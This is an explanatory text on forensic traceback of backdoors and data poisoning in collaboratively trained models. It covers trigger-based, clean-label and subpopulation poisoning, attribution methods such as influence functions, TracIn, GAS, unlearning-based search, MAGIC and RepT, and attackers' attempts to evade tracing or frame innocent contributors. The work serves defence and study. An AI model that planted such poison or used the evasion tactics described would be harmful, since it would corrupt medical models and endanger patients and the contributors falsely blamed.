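# Tracing a backdoor or defect in a jointly trained model to the contributor responsible

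## Backdoors, hidden data and the steps from an incident to a named contributor

In collaborative machine learning, several organisations train a single model together, and each holds part of the data. This appeals most where data are scarce and closely guarded. For example, a hospital rarely has enough scans of an uncommon tumour, and privacy law may forbid it to send patient records to another hospital. Several techniques let organisations train together while each keeps its data hidden from the others and from whoever runs the training. A group that trains this way is a confidential consortium, and its members are the contributors. The operator runs the training and often serves the finished model to users.

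When the finished model misbehaves, the cause may be data that one contributor supplied, either by accident or through poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training. Traceback is the whole procedure from an observed failure to a list of suspected training examples or contributors. Investigators of computer break-ins have worked this way for decades. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to poisoned neural networks and believed they were the first to do so. Documented poisoning outside the laboratory is rare. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from what the public sent them. None of those cases involved organisations training on data hidden from one another.

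Suppose ten hospitals jointly train a classifier that labels scans malignant or benign. It does well in tests, and the hospitals start using it. A year later, a radiologist notices that the model labelled a plainly malignant scan benign, and that the scan has a small grey square in one corner. When she erases the square, the label changes to malignant. She then pastes the square onto other malignant scans, and the labels on most of them change to benign. The first scan is the incident input, and the hospitals want to know which of them, if any, is responsible.

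An attack of this sort needs few poisoned examples. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and put the number at 100 to 500, with attacks typically succeeding at least 60% of the time. They argue that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples, not on the size of the training set, and their hypothetical case has 250 bad images in a million. The range covers very different kinds of model, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but a single hospital employee could supply that many images during ordinary work.

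### Backdoors and honest defects

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present. A trigger can be as simple as a grey square. NIST traces the first backdoor poisoning attack to the 2017 paper BadNets. BadNets added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class.

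BadNets is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker alters both the data and the labels. A dishonest hospital would paste the square onto malignant scans and label them benign, and any radiologist looking at them would see that the labels were wrong. In clean-label poisoning, every altered example still has a correct-looking label. The hospital might add the square only to scans that really are benign. According to NIST, clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples but require less of the attacker, who often has no control over labelling. Shan and colleagues describe clean-label attacks that use no trigger and target one unmodified input.

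Subpopulation poisoning also has no trigger, so investigators have no grey square or other pattern to find and erase. The attacker picks a group that shares features, such as older patients scanned on one make of machine, and corrupts the model's answers for the whole group. The errors look like the uneven performance that medical models often show anyway, which is why they go unnoticed for years in Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical case.

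Some defects are unintended. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, trained a standard classifier on a public collection of skin images. Of its 19,298 benign images, 8,973 contained a coloured calibration patch; none of the 2,506 malignant images did. When they pasted such patches onto malignant test images, the share that the classifier caught fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. A model trained on such data could behave as if it had a clean-label backdoor even if every label were correct. The risk grows in a consortium, because each hospital has its own equipment and habits. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* reports shortcuts of this kind that arose from differences between two individual devices. NIST cites a theoretical result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor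 is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The model's response to the grey square therefore cannot show by itself that anyone meant harm.

### Three ways to train on hidden data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Each step uses a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter showing how much a small change to that parameter would raise or lower the model's error on some examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

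In federated learning, contributors, usually called clients, keep their own data. When the clients are hospitals, a server sends them the current model, each hospital trains it further on its own scans and sends back an update, and the server averages the updates into the next version. The operator sees every hospital's update but none of its images. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) trained medical image classifiers this way across five simulated clients for 50 rounds, with five passes over the local data in each round.

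However, the updates leak information about the training data. *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging* describes how a curious server can start with a random image and label, then refine them until their gradient matches the one a hospital sent. The resulting image may resemble a real patient's. Secure aggregation is a protocol that guards against this by showing the server only the sum of the updates and hiding which contributor sent which update. *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* uses it to stop an attacker from learning whether a given patient's scans were in a centre's training set.

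In federated learning, a dishonest hospital can also tamper with the model update directly, because it computes the update itself. NIST classes this as model poisoning. It doesn't require poisoned scans, so a search for them may find nothing.

In secure multi-party computation (MPC), servers do the computing instead of the contributors. Each hospital splits its data into shares that reveal nothing individually and distributes them among a few servers, which run a cryptographic protocol on the shares and never assemble the data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) considers an arrangement in which the trained model also remains in shares, held by several model owners, as does the training record, meaning whatever the consortium keeps from training for later tracing, such as checkpoints. Users send a query and get a prediction back. As long as too few servers collude, nobody sees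 another party's data, the gradients or the model. The stronger MPC protocols also prevent a contributor from departing from the agreed computation, but a contributor can still supply poisoned scans.

The remaining option is to bring all the data to one place and process it inside protected hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes CalTrain, a prototype that uses this approach on Intel chips. Before a hospital sends any data, it requests an attestation, a record signed by the hardware that identifies the code running inside the TEE. If that is the code the hospitals agreed on, each hospital encrypts its scans, uploads them and sends the key directly into the TEE, where the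 program decrypts the scans and trains on them. The operator holds the images in encrypted form, but in CalTrain it learns their labels.

CalTrain also stores a hash of every training example, a short digest that in practice no other example shares. The hash is a simple form of commitment, which ties a contributor to its data without revealing them. If an investigator later demands a suspicious scan, the hospital cannot substitute a harmless one undetected, because the hashes would differ.

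All three settings govern who can look at the data during training, while differential privacy limits what anyone can infer afterwards. It mathematically bounds how much one record, or in a stricter version one whole contributor, can change the distribution of what the training releases. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise. A bound on each contributor's effect also limits the evidence that contributor leaves behind. Secure aggregation similarly removes the individual updates that an investigator would want to compare.

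### Confidentiality against accountability

Gu and colleagues write that "data confidentiality is in conflict with model accountability in distributed collaborative learning." Because contributors keep their data private, nobody can inspect it before training or after an incident. Mislabelled scans that a curator would have thrown out therefore get into training, and Rose and colleagues note that the usual methods of cleaning a dataset do not transfer directly to private training. A company that trains on its own data and finds a backdoor still has the dataset, and perhaps a record of where each image came from. The ten hospitals have a set of parameters that blends thousands of small adjustments, and the scans remain behind ten separate firewalls.

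Gu and colleagues argue that the links between data, participants and model are completely gone by then. This is about right for federated learning with secure aggregation, but a little too strong for plain federated learning, where an operator who stores each hospital's updates keeps some link. In both cases the loss results from how people have designed these systems. CalTrain was a first attempt to prevent it through design, by recording the source of each example inside the protected hardware.

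### From the incident to a consequence

Tracing a backdoor or defect always requires somebody to notice the behaviour, rule out ordinary error, find the responsible data, link that data to a contributor, establish fault and impose a consequence, in that order.

A backdoor is hard to notice because it stays dormant on scans without the trigger, so the model still passes accuracy tests. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection in health care would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and more than a year in federated learning, where privacy rules also hinder comparison across institutions. These estimates are judgements about hypothetical attacks, and nobody has measured detection times. Rose and colleagues assume that users who report failures are honest, but concede that a malicious user could submit an input chosen to incriminate a particular contributor. They suggest commitments as a possible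 safeguard.

The next step is to determine whether the training data contributed to the incident. Every classifier makes mistakes, and Shan and colleagues note that the incident could also be an evasion attack, in which someone manipulates the input to a clean model. The radiologist's experiment with the square does not quite rule out an evasion attack, because a single pattern can mislead a classifier on a wide range of inputs even when nobody has interfered with its training. Fime and colleagues recount earlier work on such patterns, called universal perturbations.

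If the training data caused the incident, the investigator must find which data were responsible. Shan and colleagues start from the model, the full training set and the incident input, and search for groups of examples, because poisoning needs a critical mass of examples to work. Rose and colleagues rank the contributors directly instead of listing examples. They reason that an accusation has to name a party anyway, and that scores for individual records could reveal whose records were in the training set. A method that identifies examples still needs a way to connect them to a source. Shan and colleagues rely on logs of where the data came from, and without those logs their method can identify suspicious images but not who contributed them.

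Tracing a defect to a contributor does not establish that the contributor was at fault. Gu and colleagues allow for participants who poison on purpose, participants whose data are bad, and honest participants whose machines an attacker has taken over. One error can also have two causes. In one of their test cases, the training images closest to a misclassified face included both planted images and images already mislabelled in the public dataset. Someone usually has to examine the original data to tell such cases apart. This is the job of an arbiter, the person or body that the consortium allows to open sealed records or data after an incident.

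Naming a contributor may lead to something mild, such as retraining without certain scans, or to expulsion or a lawsuit. Rose and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent data owner. They therefore aim for a high true positive rate (the share of guilty parties correctly accused) while keeping the false positive rate (the share of innocent parties wrongly accused) very low. Errors also accumulate with each step of an investigation. An investigator might be right nine times in ten about each of four things: whether training data caused the failure, which data, whose data, and whether there was fault. If the errors are independent, the whole account is right only about 66% of the time.

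### Data, accounts, organisations and people

The question of who did it has several correct answers. Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes the machine a computer attack came from, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In his example, the traffic comes from an 84-year-old Arkansas woman's computer, which a man in Greece has taken over, and the man belongs to a Russian crime group. According to Lin, which answer matters depends on what the person asking wants to do.

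The ten hospitals need to distinguish the data, the account, the organisation and the person. The data are the scans with the grey square. The account is the login or encryption key used to submit them, say Hospital 7's. The organisation is Hospital 7, and the person is whoever put the square there. The consortium needs to identify only the data to repair the model, but it needs to identify the organisation to suspend a member, and a prosecutor needs to identify the person. Statistical methods and upload records can trace the data only as far as the account. CalTrain rejects data that do not match a registered participant's key, which proves that somebody with Hospital 7's key encrypted the scans. However, a radiology technician with a grudge, an outsider with a stolen key and a hospital acting on its director's orders would all leave the same trace.

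The person responsible may also be someone other than a contributor. NIST notes that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the training code, particularly when the data owners outsource training to a more powerful party, and cites an attack that manipulates only the randomness used in training. The operator, or a supplier of its software, could therefore be responsible. So could an intruder, and Shan and colleagues describe one who breaks into the server after the data have passed every check and just before training begins. Attestation limits what the operator can do, provided that the hospitals have really examined the code they approved. Tracing that examines only contributors cannot identify an operator or an intruder, and it can cast suspicion on an innocent contributor. UTrace returns a ranking of all contributors and a list of those whose scores exceed a threshold. That list can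 be empty, but a ranking of ten hospitals always puts one at the top, even when all ten are innocent.

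## Linking a model's behaviour to individual training examples

Data attribution means estimating how much particular training data contributed to a particular model output. The basic question is whether the output would have been different without a given training example. For the ten hospitals, the output is the label "benign" on the malignant scan with the grey square, and any training scan could be a cause. A data attribution method gives each scan an influence score, an estimate of how strongly that scan pushed the model towards the label.

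A direct way to test whether a scan is responsible is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the label changes. Testing each image once in a training set of 50,000 would take 50,000 retrainings. This would still miss examples that cause the behaviour only in combination, so an investigator would also have to test combinations. A set of n examples has 2ⁿ subsets, which for 300 scans is a 91-digit number. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source library for data attribution, notes that an exact solution using Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing credit among members of a team, would take 2ⁿ retrainings.

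Retraining is an imperfect test too. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They retrained a classifier on many subsets of the data, several times per subset. For the typical test image, the variance due to chance was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset. In two language tasks the ratio was well below one. If an investigator left out one scan and the label changed, the cause could easily be chance rather than the missing scan.

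*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is how a newly trained model would behave, on average, without a given training example. The second is how this specific model would have behaved without it if the rest of its training had been identical, including the starting parameters and the order of the data. The hospitals have one deployed model and one incident, so an accusation depends on the second question, but until recently methods could address only the first.

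### Influence functions

Influence functions come from classical statistics, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. They replace retraining with a calculation on the finished model. The calculation uses the loss, the number that measures the model's error on an example and that training tries to reduce. Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and g(x) for the gradient of the loss on the incident input x. For the incident, the investigator treats the model's own answer, "benign", as if it were the correct label, because the aim is to explain that answer. In the form given by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, the influence of z on x is

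I(z, x) ≈ (1/n) · g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where n is the number of training examples. A positive value means that removing z would raise the loss on the answer "benign", so the model would be less inclined to give it.

H is the Hessian, a table that records how the training loss curves as the parameters change. The parameters can be pictured as resting at the bottom of a valley. Removing a training example gives them a small push, which hardly moves them where the valley walls are steep but moves them a long way where the floor is nearly flat. Multiplying g(z) by the inverse of H converts the push into the distance moved. Multiplying the result by g(x), entry by entry, and summing the products converts that distance into a change in the incident's loss.

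The derivation assumes a valley with a single lowest point and training that has reached it. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. A model with a million parameters also has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so practical versions of the method have to approximate it. Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier and got less than 69% precision and recall, meaning that more than 31% of the flagged images were clean and more than 31% of the poisoned images were missed. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

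### Following the training run

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, does without the Hessian and looks at the training run itself. Each time training uses an example, the parameters move a little and the loss on the incident input goes up or down. TracIn adds up those changes for each example. Recomputing them at every step would be expensive, so the version that investigators would normally use works from saved checkpoints:

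TracIn(z, x) = Σₜ (ηₜ / b) · gₜ(x)ᵀ gₜ(z)

The sum runs over the checkpoints t. The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of a training step, and b is the number of examples in each step. The inner product gₜ(x)ᵀgₜ(z) is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. A step that improves the model on the training scan then also makes it more confident of its answer on the incident.

The checkpoint version scores every example at every checkpoint, whether or not training had just used it. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that this helps because two identical copies of a scan in the training set should get the same score. A strict step-by-step account could score them very differently because one copy happened to come up earlier.

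A model with two parameters and a single checkpoint shows how gradient length can distort TracIn's ranking. Suppose the incident's gradient is (1, 0), a clean scan's is (3, 4) and a poisoned scan's is (0.09, 0.01). The inner product with the incident's gradient is 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3 for the clean scan and 0.09 for the poisoned one, so TracIn would score the clean scan about 33 times higher. Yet the poisoned scan's gradient points almost exactly in the incident's direction, and its score is low only because the gradient is short. Dividing each inner product by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them. The clean gradient has length 5 and the poisoned one about 0.0906, so their cosines are 3/5 = 0.60 and about 0.99, which reverses the ranking.

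Including the Hessian would not necessarily have helped. If the loss curves independently in the two directions, the inverse Hessian divides both scores by the same number and does not change their order.

Hammoudeh and Lowd apply this correction at every checkpoint and call the result gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS(z, x) = Σₜ (ηₜ / b) · gₜ(x)ᵀ gₜ(z) / (‖gₜ(x)‖ ‖gₜ(z)‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a gradient. Apart from the division, the procedure is the same as TracIn's and needs the same checkpoints.

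### Why well-learned poison has small gradients

The short gradient in the example is typical of poison that works. By the chain rule, an example's gradient is the product of how much the loss changes with the model's output and how much the output changes with the parameters. In a two-class classifier with the usual loss, the size of the first factor is one minus the probability that the model gives to the example's label. This factor is 0.4 for a difficult clean scan whose label gets a probability of 0.6, but only 0.001, or 400 times smaller, for a poisoned scan whose label gets 0.999. A grey square that always accompanies the same label is about the easiest pattern in the dataset to learn, so the model soon becomes almost certain of the labels of scans that contain it, and their gradients shrink to almost nothing. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the resulting bias the low-loss penalty and find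 it in every gradient-based estimator they examined.

They demonstrated it with a deliberately easy case, training classifiers to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus 150 images of the handwritten digit zero, labelled "airplane". Models trained without the zeros labelled other handwritten zeros more or less at random, while those trained with them labelled every zero an airplane. The 150 images were plainly the cause, and they looked nothing like the rest of the data. Even so, across 30 trained models, none of the four standard estimators consistently placed zeros among its five most influential images, and influence functions ranked frogs at the top. For most of training, the zeros' losses had been several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs. After normalisation, the top five were consistently zeros for every estimator, and GAS did best by a wide margin.

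Methods that use checkpoints did much better in this experiment than methods that use only the finished model. The finished model has already learned the poisoned examples, so their gradients are small. Some earlier checkpoints were saved while those examples still had a high loss and were noticeably changing the parameters. A consortium that deletes its checkpoints after training therefore loses some of its best evidence.

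Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested published backdoor attacks on a speech recogniser and an image classifier, and published poisoning attacks on a text classifier and, with clean labels, on images. The poisoned share of the training data was as low as 0.07%. Given one input that the attack had targeted, GAS and a variant that normalises each layer's gradient separately identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly in the speech and text attacks, and found most of them in the two image attacks. The variant treats layers separately because gradients are spread unevenly across them. In one of the networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, and could obscure the contribution of the layers between them.

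However, normalising removes the gradient's magnitude, so GAS can score an example with a tiny gradient, which may have had a tiny effect, as highly as one with a large gradient. GAS measures only how well two gradients agree in direction and does not estimate how the model would have behaved without an example. A few honest scans that resemble the incident could receive high cosines even if removing them would have changed nothing. GAS is therefore a good way to decide which scans to examine, but a weaker basis for saying that a given scan caused the failure.

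A ranking always puts some example first, even if none is poisoned, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also look at the distribution of the scores. For an ordinary test input, the GAS scores of the training examples roughly follow a bell curve. For an input that an attack has targeted, the poisoned examples form a separate cluster at the high end. Hammoudeh and Lowd subtract the median from each score, divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot distort, and check whether an unusual number of examples lie far above the median. The investigator has to choose how many outliers count as unusual, and attacks with fewer poisoned examples than that are much harder to detect.

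Hammoudeh and Lowd's repair procedure deletes the outliers, retrains the model and repeats until the model stops making the error. They point out that this succeeds by definition. It is a sensible way to fix a model, but the error's disappearance is weak evidence of guilt, since deleting enough data would eventually change most predictions. They also warn that an attacker could plant examples to provoke excessive deletion, and suggest a limit beyond which a person takes over.

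### Poisoning as a group effect

Each of these scores applies to a single example, but poisoned examples take effect as a group. Suppose that Hospital 7 supplied 200 scans with the grey square and that 150 would have been enough to plant the backdoor. Removing any one scan leaves 199, so the backdoor remains. The answer to the counterfactual question is therefore "no" for each scan, even though it is "yes" for all 200 together. This group effect is behind the critical mass that Shan and colleagues describe. It also explains the low-loss penalty, because the scans with the square all teach the model the same association, and each looks redundant once the model has learned from the others.

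Shan and colleagues search for the responsible group by elimination. Deciding whether a group of examples is unnecessary for the misbehaviour is easier than working out how much each example contributed. Their procedure relies on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves roughly as if some data had never been used. It has four steps:

1. For every training example, compute a gradient that represents the effect of not having learned from it. The loss for this gradient compares the model's output with a blank label that gives every class the same probability. To save time, the method uses only the last layer of the network, and in large models only 1% of that layer's weights.
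2. Sort the examples into two clusters, so that examples with similar gradients, and hence similar effects on the parameters, end up together.
3. Unlearn one cluster by training the original model a little further, so that it gives equal probabilities on that cluster while keeping its answers on everything else.
4. Run the incident input through the altered model. If the altered model is at least as confident of the wrong answer as the original was, clear the cluster.

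The investigator then splits the data that remain and tests again, until nothing more can be cleared. Whatever is left is the suspected poison.

Unlearning innocent data tends to raise the model's confidence in the wrong answer, because poison makes up a larger share of the data that remains. With a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, the incident's average loss before unlearning was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 91% for the wrong answer. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, or about 98%, while unlearning the poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1%. This gap is wide enough that the threshold for clearing a cluster does not need to be precise. Clean-label poison is closer to the honest data, and the method needed more rounds to trace it, averaging 10.7 for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 compared with 3.2 for BadNets.

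### How well the search worked

Shan and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 incidents for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. The datasets covered photographs, faces and malware. They report that the lowest precision among the nine was 98.4% and the lowest recall was 96.8%. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, where influence functions had stayed below 69%, the method reached 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall in about 11 minutes on a single graphics processor. The slowest task, with 2.6 million face images, took about three and a half hours.

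They also adapted four existing defences for use after an attack, which did well only in easy cases. One of them, which looks for statistical traces of poison in the model's internal features, had 95.3% precision against BadNets on CIFAR-10 but 2.1% against the malware backdoor. Another, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, found nothing when the trigger was a physical object such as a pair of glasses.

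The dirty-label attacks in these tests poisoned 10% of the training data, or about 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. At the reported rates, the method would correctly flag about 4,945 of those and wrongly flag about 25 others. If those 25 came from several hospitals, it would still be clear which hospital had supplied the poisoned images. Medical researchers worry about much smaller attacks, with a few hundred poisoned images among a million. Such an attack would leave far less evidence, and these rates can't be assumed to hold for it. The clean-label attacks used fewer poisoned examples, and recall was generally a little lower for them.

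The poisoned examples that the search missed were mostly ones that did not work. In the attack with the glasses, Shan and colleagues removed the poisoned photographs that the search had missed and launched the attack again. Its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random. These misses are harmless for repairing the model but matter more for assigning blame, because the search may entirely miss a contributor whose poison failed or whose share of a joint attack did little.

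Shan and colleagues then gave attackers full knowledge of the tracing method and read access to all the training data. The attackers tried moving the poison closer to honest examples, adding harmless filler images between the two clusters, splitting the poison into separate groups, and combining two triggers in one input. Every attempt to disguise the poison also weakened the attack. In the face-recognition test, 10,000 filler images cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21.0%, while tracing precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%. That fall in precision is modest, but larger than the "less than 4%" in the paper's summary. How much a weaker attack matters depends on the attacker's purpose. Misdiagnosing a particular patient requires a trigger that works nearly every time, but an attacker who wants to discredit the model might be content with one success in five.

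The same procedure can also check whether poisoning was involved at all. An ordinary mistake or an evasion attack depends on fine details of the trained model, which unlearning any large part of the data tends to disturb. If neither cluster can be cleared in the first round, the method classifies the incident as not due to poisoning. It was correct every time for four kinds of evasion attack and for a random selection of ordinary errors. A defect like the coloured patches in skin images would be a harder test, because it depends on an identifiable group of training images. The search should find that group but could not show that nobody planted it. Shan and colleagues concede that their method, too, is vulnerable to incident inputs made to incriminate an innocent supplier, and they want a person to confirm any result before anybody acts on it.

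The method assumes full access to the training data, because its first step computes a gradient for each scan and its unlearning step continues training on all of them. None of the ten hospitals has that access. The method also assumes that attackers could alter only their own data and poisoned at most half of the total, so it doesn't cover a hospital that tampered with its model updates.

### Measuring accuracy when nobody knows the culprit

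In a staged attack, the researcher knows which examples are poisoned and can check whether the attribution method identifies them. Ordinary data has no such list, so researchers compare the method's predictions with the results of actual retraining. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The researcher trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training data. For each subset, the attribution method predicts the model's output on a test input, usually by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and around 0 if its ordering is no better than chance.

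All this retraining is expensive, and cutting corners distorts the result. Vary and colleagues show that chance differences between training runs lower the measured correlation by a factor of

1 / √(1 + λ/R)

where R is the number of retrainings per subset and λ is the ratio of chance variation to real variation, the 3.43 they found for CIFAR-10. With that value, a flawless method would score just under 0.5 with one retraining per subset and about 0.75 with the customary five. Low scores in the literature are partly a product of the test, and two papers that used different numbers of retrainings are hard to compare. Vary and colleagues estimate the chance variation and subtract it, which let them reproduce five-retraining scores with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also correct a bias that comes from using too few subsets. With that correction, 32 subsets gave the accuracy that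 otherwise took 96.

TRAK, published by Park and colleagues in 2023, made attribution practical for larger datasets. It computes the gradient of every training example at several trained models or checkpoints, then compresses each one with a random projection so that it takes far less space to store. TRAK is one of several scalable approximations to influence functions. Another, EK-FAC, uses a more elaborate approximation of the Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom found that both methods' predictions correlated weakly with the results of real retraining, with an LDS below 0.4 in their tests, and were of the wrong order of magnitude.

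Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, computes the influence function exactly. Each training step calculates new parameters from the current ones and a few examples. If every step is smooth and the randomness is fixed, calculus gives the derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight, where one means the example takes part normally and zero means it is absent. MAGIC works backwards from the incident through every training step and adds up each example's contribution. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier methods, and it did similarly well on a language model. Part of the gap may come from the test, which measured predictions about one specific model, while TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict average behaviour. However, it is the right test for an incident involving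 one deployed model.

MAGIC's running time also suits an investigation. For a single test input, it takes three to five times as long as training the model, or 15 minutes for the CIFAR-10 classifier. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower for that task. MAGIC becomes the slower method for large numbers of inputs, because it has to run backwards through training once for each. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this time by attributing mixtures of inputs and reconstructing the individual scores from a limited number of runs. Hospitals that had collected twenty scans with the grey square could attribute them as one mixture and obtain the combined influence on all twenty from one backward run.

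MAGIC requires a more detailed training record than any of the older methods. The investigator needs the starting parameters, the examples and their exact order, because the calculation revisits every step. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight never causes an abrupt change in the result, and many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom's simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The method then cannot attribute any behaviour to data used only in those early steps, which may be acceptable in research but would be awkward in a dispute between hospitals.

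### Why a high score may not carry over to poison

An LDS of 0.96 measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing examples at random. A random 1% of the hospitals' data contains about 1% of the poisoned scans, and the backdoor survives their removal. Traceback depends on the effect of removing all the poisoned scans and nothing else. Practical attribution methods generally assume, as *Bergson* explains, that removing a group has roughly the same effect as the sum of removing its members one by one. That assumption fails when 200 scans reinforce one another. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that adding up individual scores can discard joint effects, and that the LDS tests only how useful such sums are.

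MAGIC shares this assumption. It calculates the slope of the model's output with all the data present and extrapolates from it in a straight line. The line fits less well further from that starting point, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC's predictions become less accurate as they remove more of the data, up to 20%. Removing the scans from a hospital that supplied a tenth of them would fall well outside the range in which the predictions were nearly perfect.

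Other measures come closer to the forensic task. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes retrieval benchmarks, in which the researcher knows which examples support an output and checks whether the method ranks them first. Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests on poisoned data are of this type. For models that are too large to retrain, *LoRIF* (2026) uses the tail-patch score. The researcher trains the finished model for one more step on the examples that a method ranks highest, then measures how much more likely the output becomes. Across nearly all the methods compared there, this score agreed closely with the LDS. However, it shows only that the chosen examples can strengthen a behaviour. A few new scans with a grey square would also do that, even if they had never been in the training set.

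Ilyas and Engstrom evaluated MAGIC on random deletions of training examples, not on planted backdoors. The strongest results on planted backdoors, from GAS and from Shan and colleagues, date from 2021 and 2022. A direct comparison would have to run all three methods on the same poisoned model and count how many planted examples each one finds and how many innocent ones it flags.

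## Tracing backdoors in language models

Suppose the ten hospitals also build a language model that drafts discharge summaries from doctors' notes. A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers first pretrain it on a large, general collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples. Each of the hospitals' examples pairs a prompt (the notes) with a response (the summary a doctor wrote).

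A summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. The scan classifier could only fail by giving the wrong label, but this summary has hundreds of words and most of them are right, so the investigator must decide exactly what went wrong before looking for its source. The trigger may also be a phrase in the notes, a style of writing, a topic or a type of task, rather than a grey square that can be erased.

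The gradients are also far larger. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gradient of one example takes up 25.1 gigabytes in a model with seven billion parameters. The gradients of 5,000 examples would take up about 125 terabytes, and TracIn and GAS would need a new set at every checkpoint. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. This reduces the gradient to 8 megabytes per example, but gradient-based methods still have to detect a faint signal among millions of numbers.

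### Representation gradient tracing

As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, the token's representation. Li and colleagues' method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), compares examples by these lists instead of by parameter gradients. It has five steps:

1. On a small set of examples, compare each layer's representations with those of the layer before, and choose the layer where they differ most. If no layer stands out, use the last one.
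2. For each training example, save the representation of the last token in the prompt. The model has read the whole prompt by then, so this list should summarise it.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response. It shows how that representation would have to change to make the response more likely.
4. Join the two lists into one signature, and compute a signature for the incident in the same way.
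5. Rank the training examples by the cosine between their signatures and the incident's.

If H(z) is the saved representation and g(z) the gradient from step 3, the influence score is

I(z, x) = cos( [H(z), g(z)], [H(x), g(x)] )

The signature takes about 14 kilobytes per example. A similar calculation on the individual tokens of a highly ranked training example shows which words matter. In a model that had learned the false symbol "Na" for silver, this calculation picked out the "Na" in the training text.

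Li and colleagues tested RepT on 5,000 instruction-response pairs. They had poisoned 250 of these (5%) by putting the letters "TY" before the prompt and changing the sentiment of the response. They fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters, and each then produced the altered sentiment on more than 99% of new prompts with the trigger. Models trained on clean data never did. For a typical incident, RepT's 250 highest-ranked examples included more than 249 of the poisoned ones. The six gradient methods they compared it with found between 10 and 19, and picking at random would have found 12 or 13.

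Li and colleagues attribute the failure of the gradient methods partly to the data. The poisoned examples were ordinary instructions on all sorts of subjects, so their gradients mostly reflected the same things as those of clean examples. Gradient length also distorted the scores. An example's gradient is an average over the tokens of its response, and short responses tend to have longer gradients, which inflates their scores. Dividing by the gradient's length, as GAS does, is not enough to fix this. LESS, which also uses cosines, found at most 19 of the 250 poisoned examples, though Li and colleagues did not test GAS. Gradient methods did better when the poisoned examples shared a distinct subject. Among 1,000 examples that included 100 false statements about silver, the best gradient method found between 39 and 53 of the false statements, and RepT found at least 93.

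Like GAS, RepT finds training examples that resemble the incident but does not show that they caused it. Every poisoned prompt and every test prompt contained "TY", so an investigator who already suspected those letters could have found all 250 poisoned prompts with a text search. One advantage of RepT for a consortium is that each hospital could compute signatures for its own notes behind its own firewall. However, a hospital that had planted the backdoor would then be preparing the evidence used to identify it.

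### A small, constant number of poisoned documents

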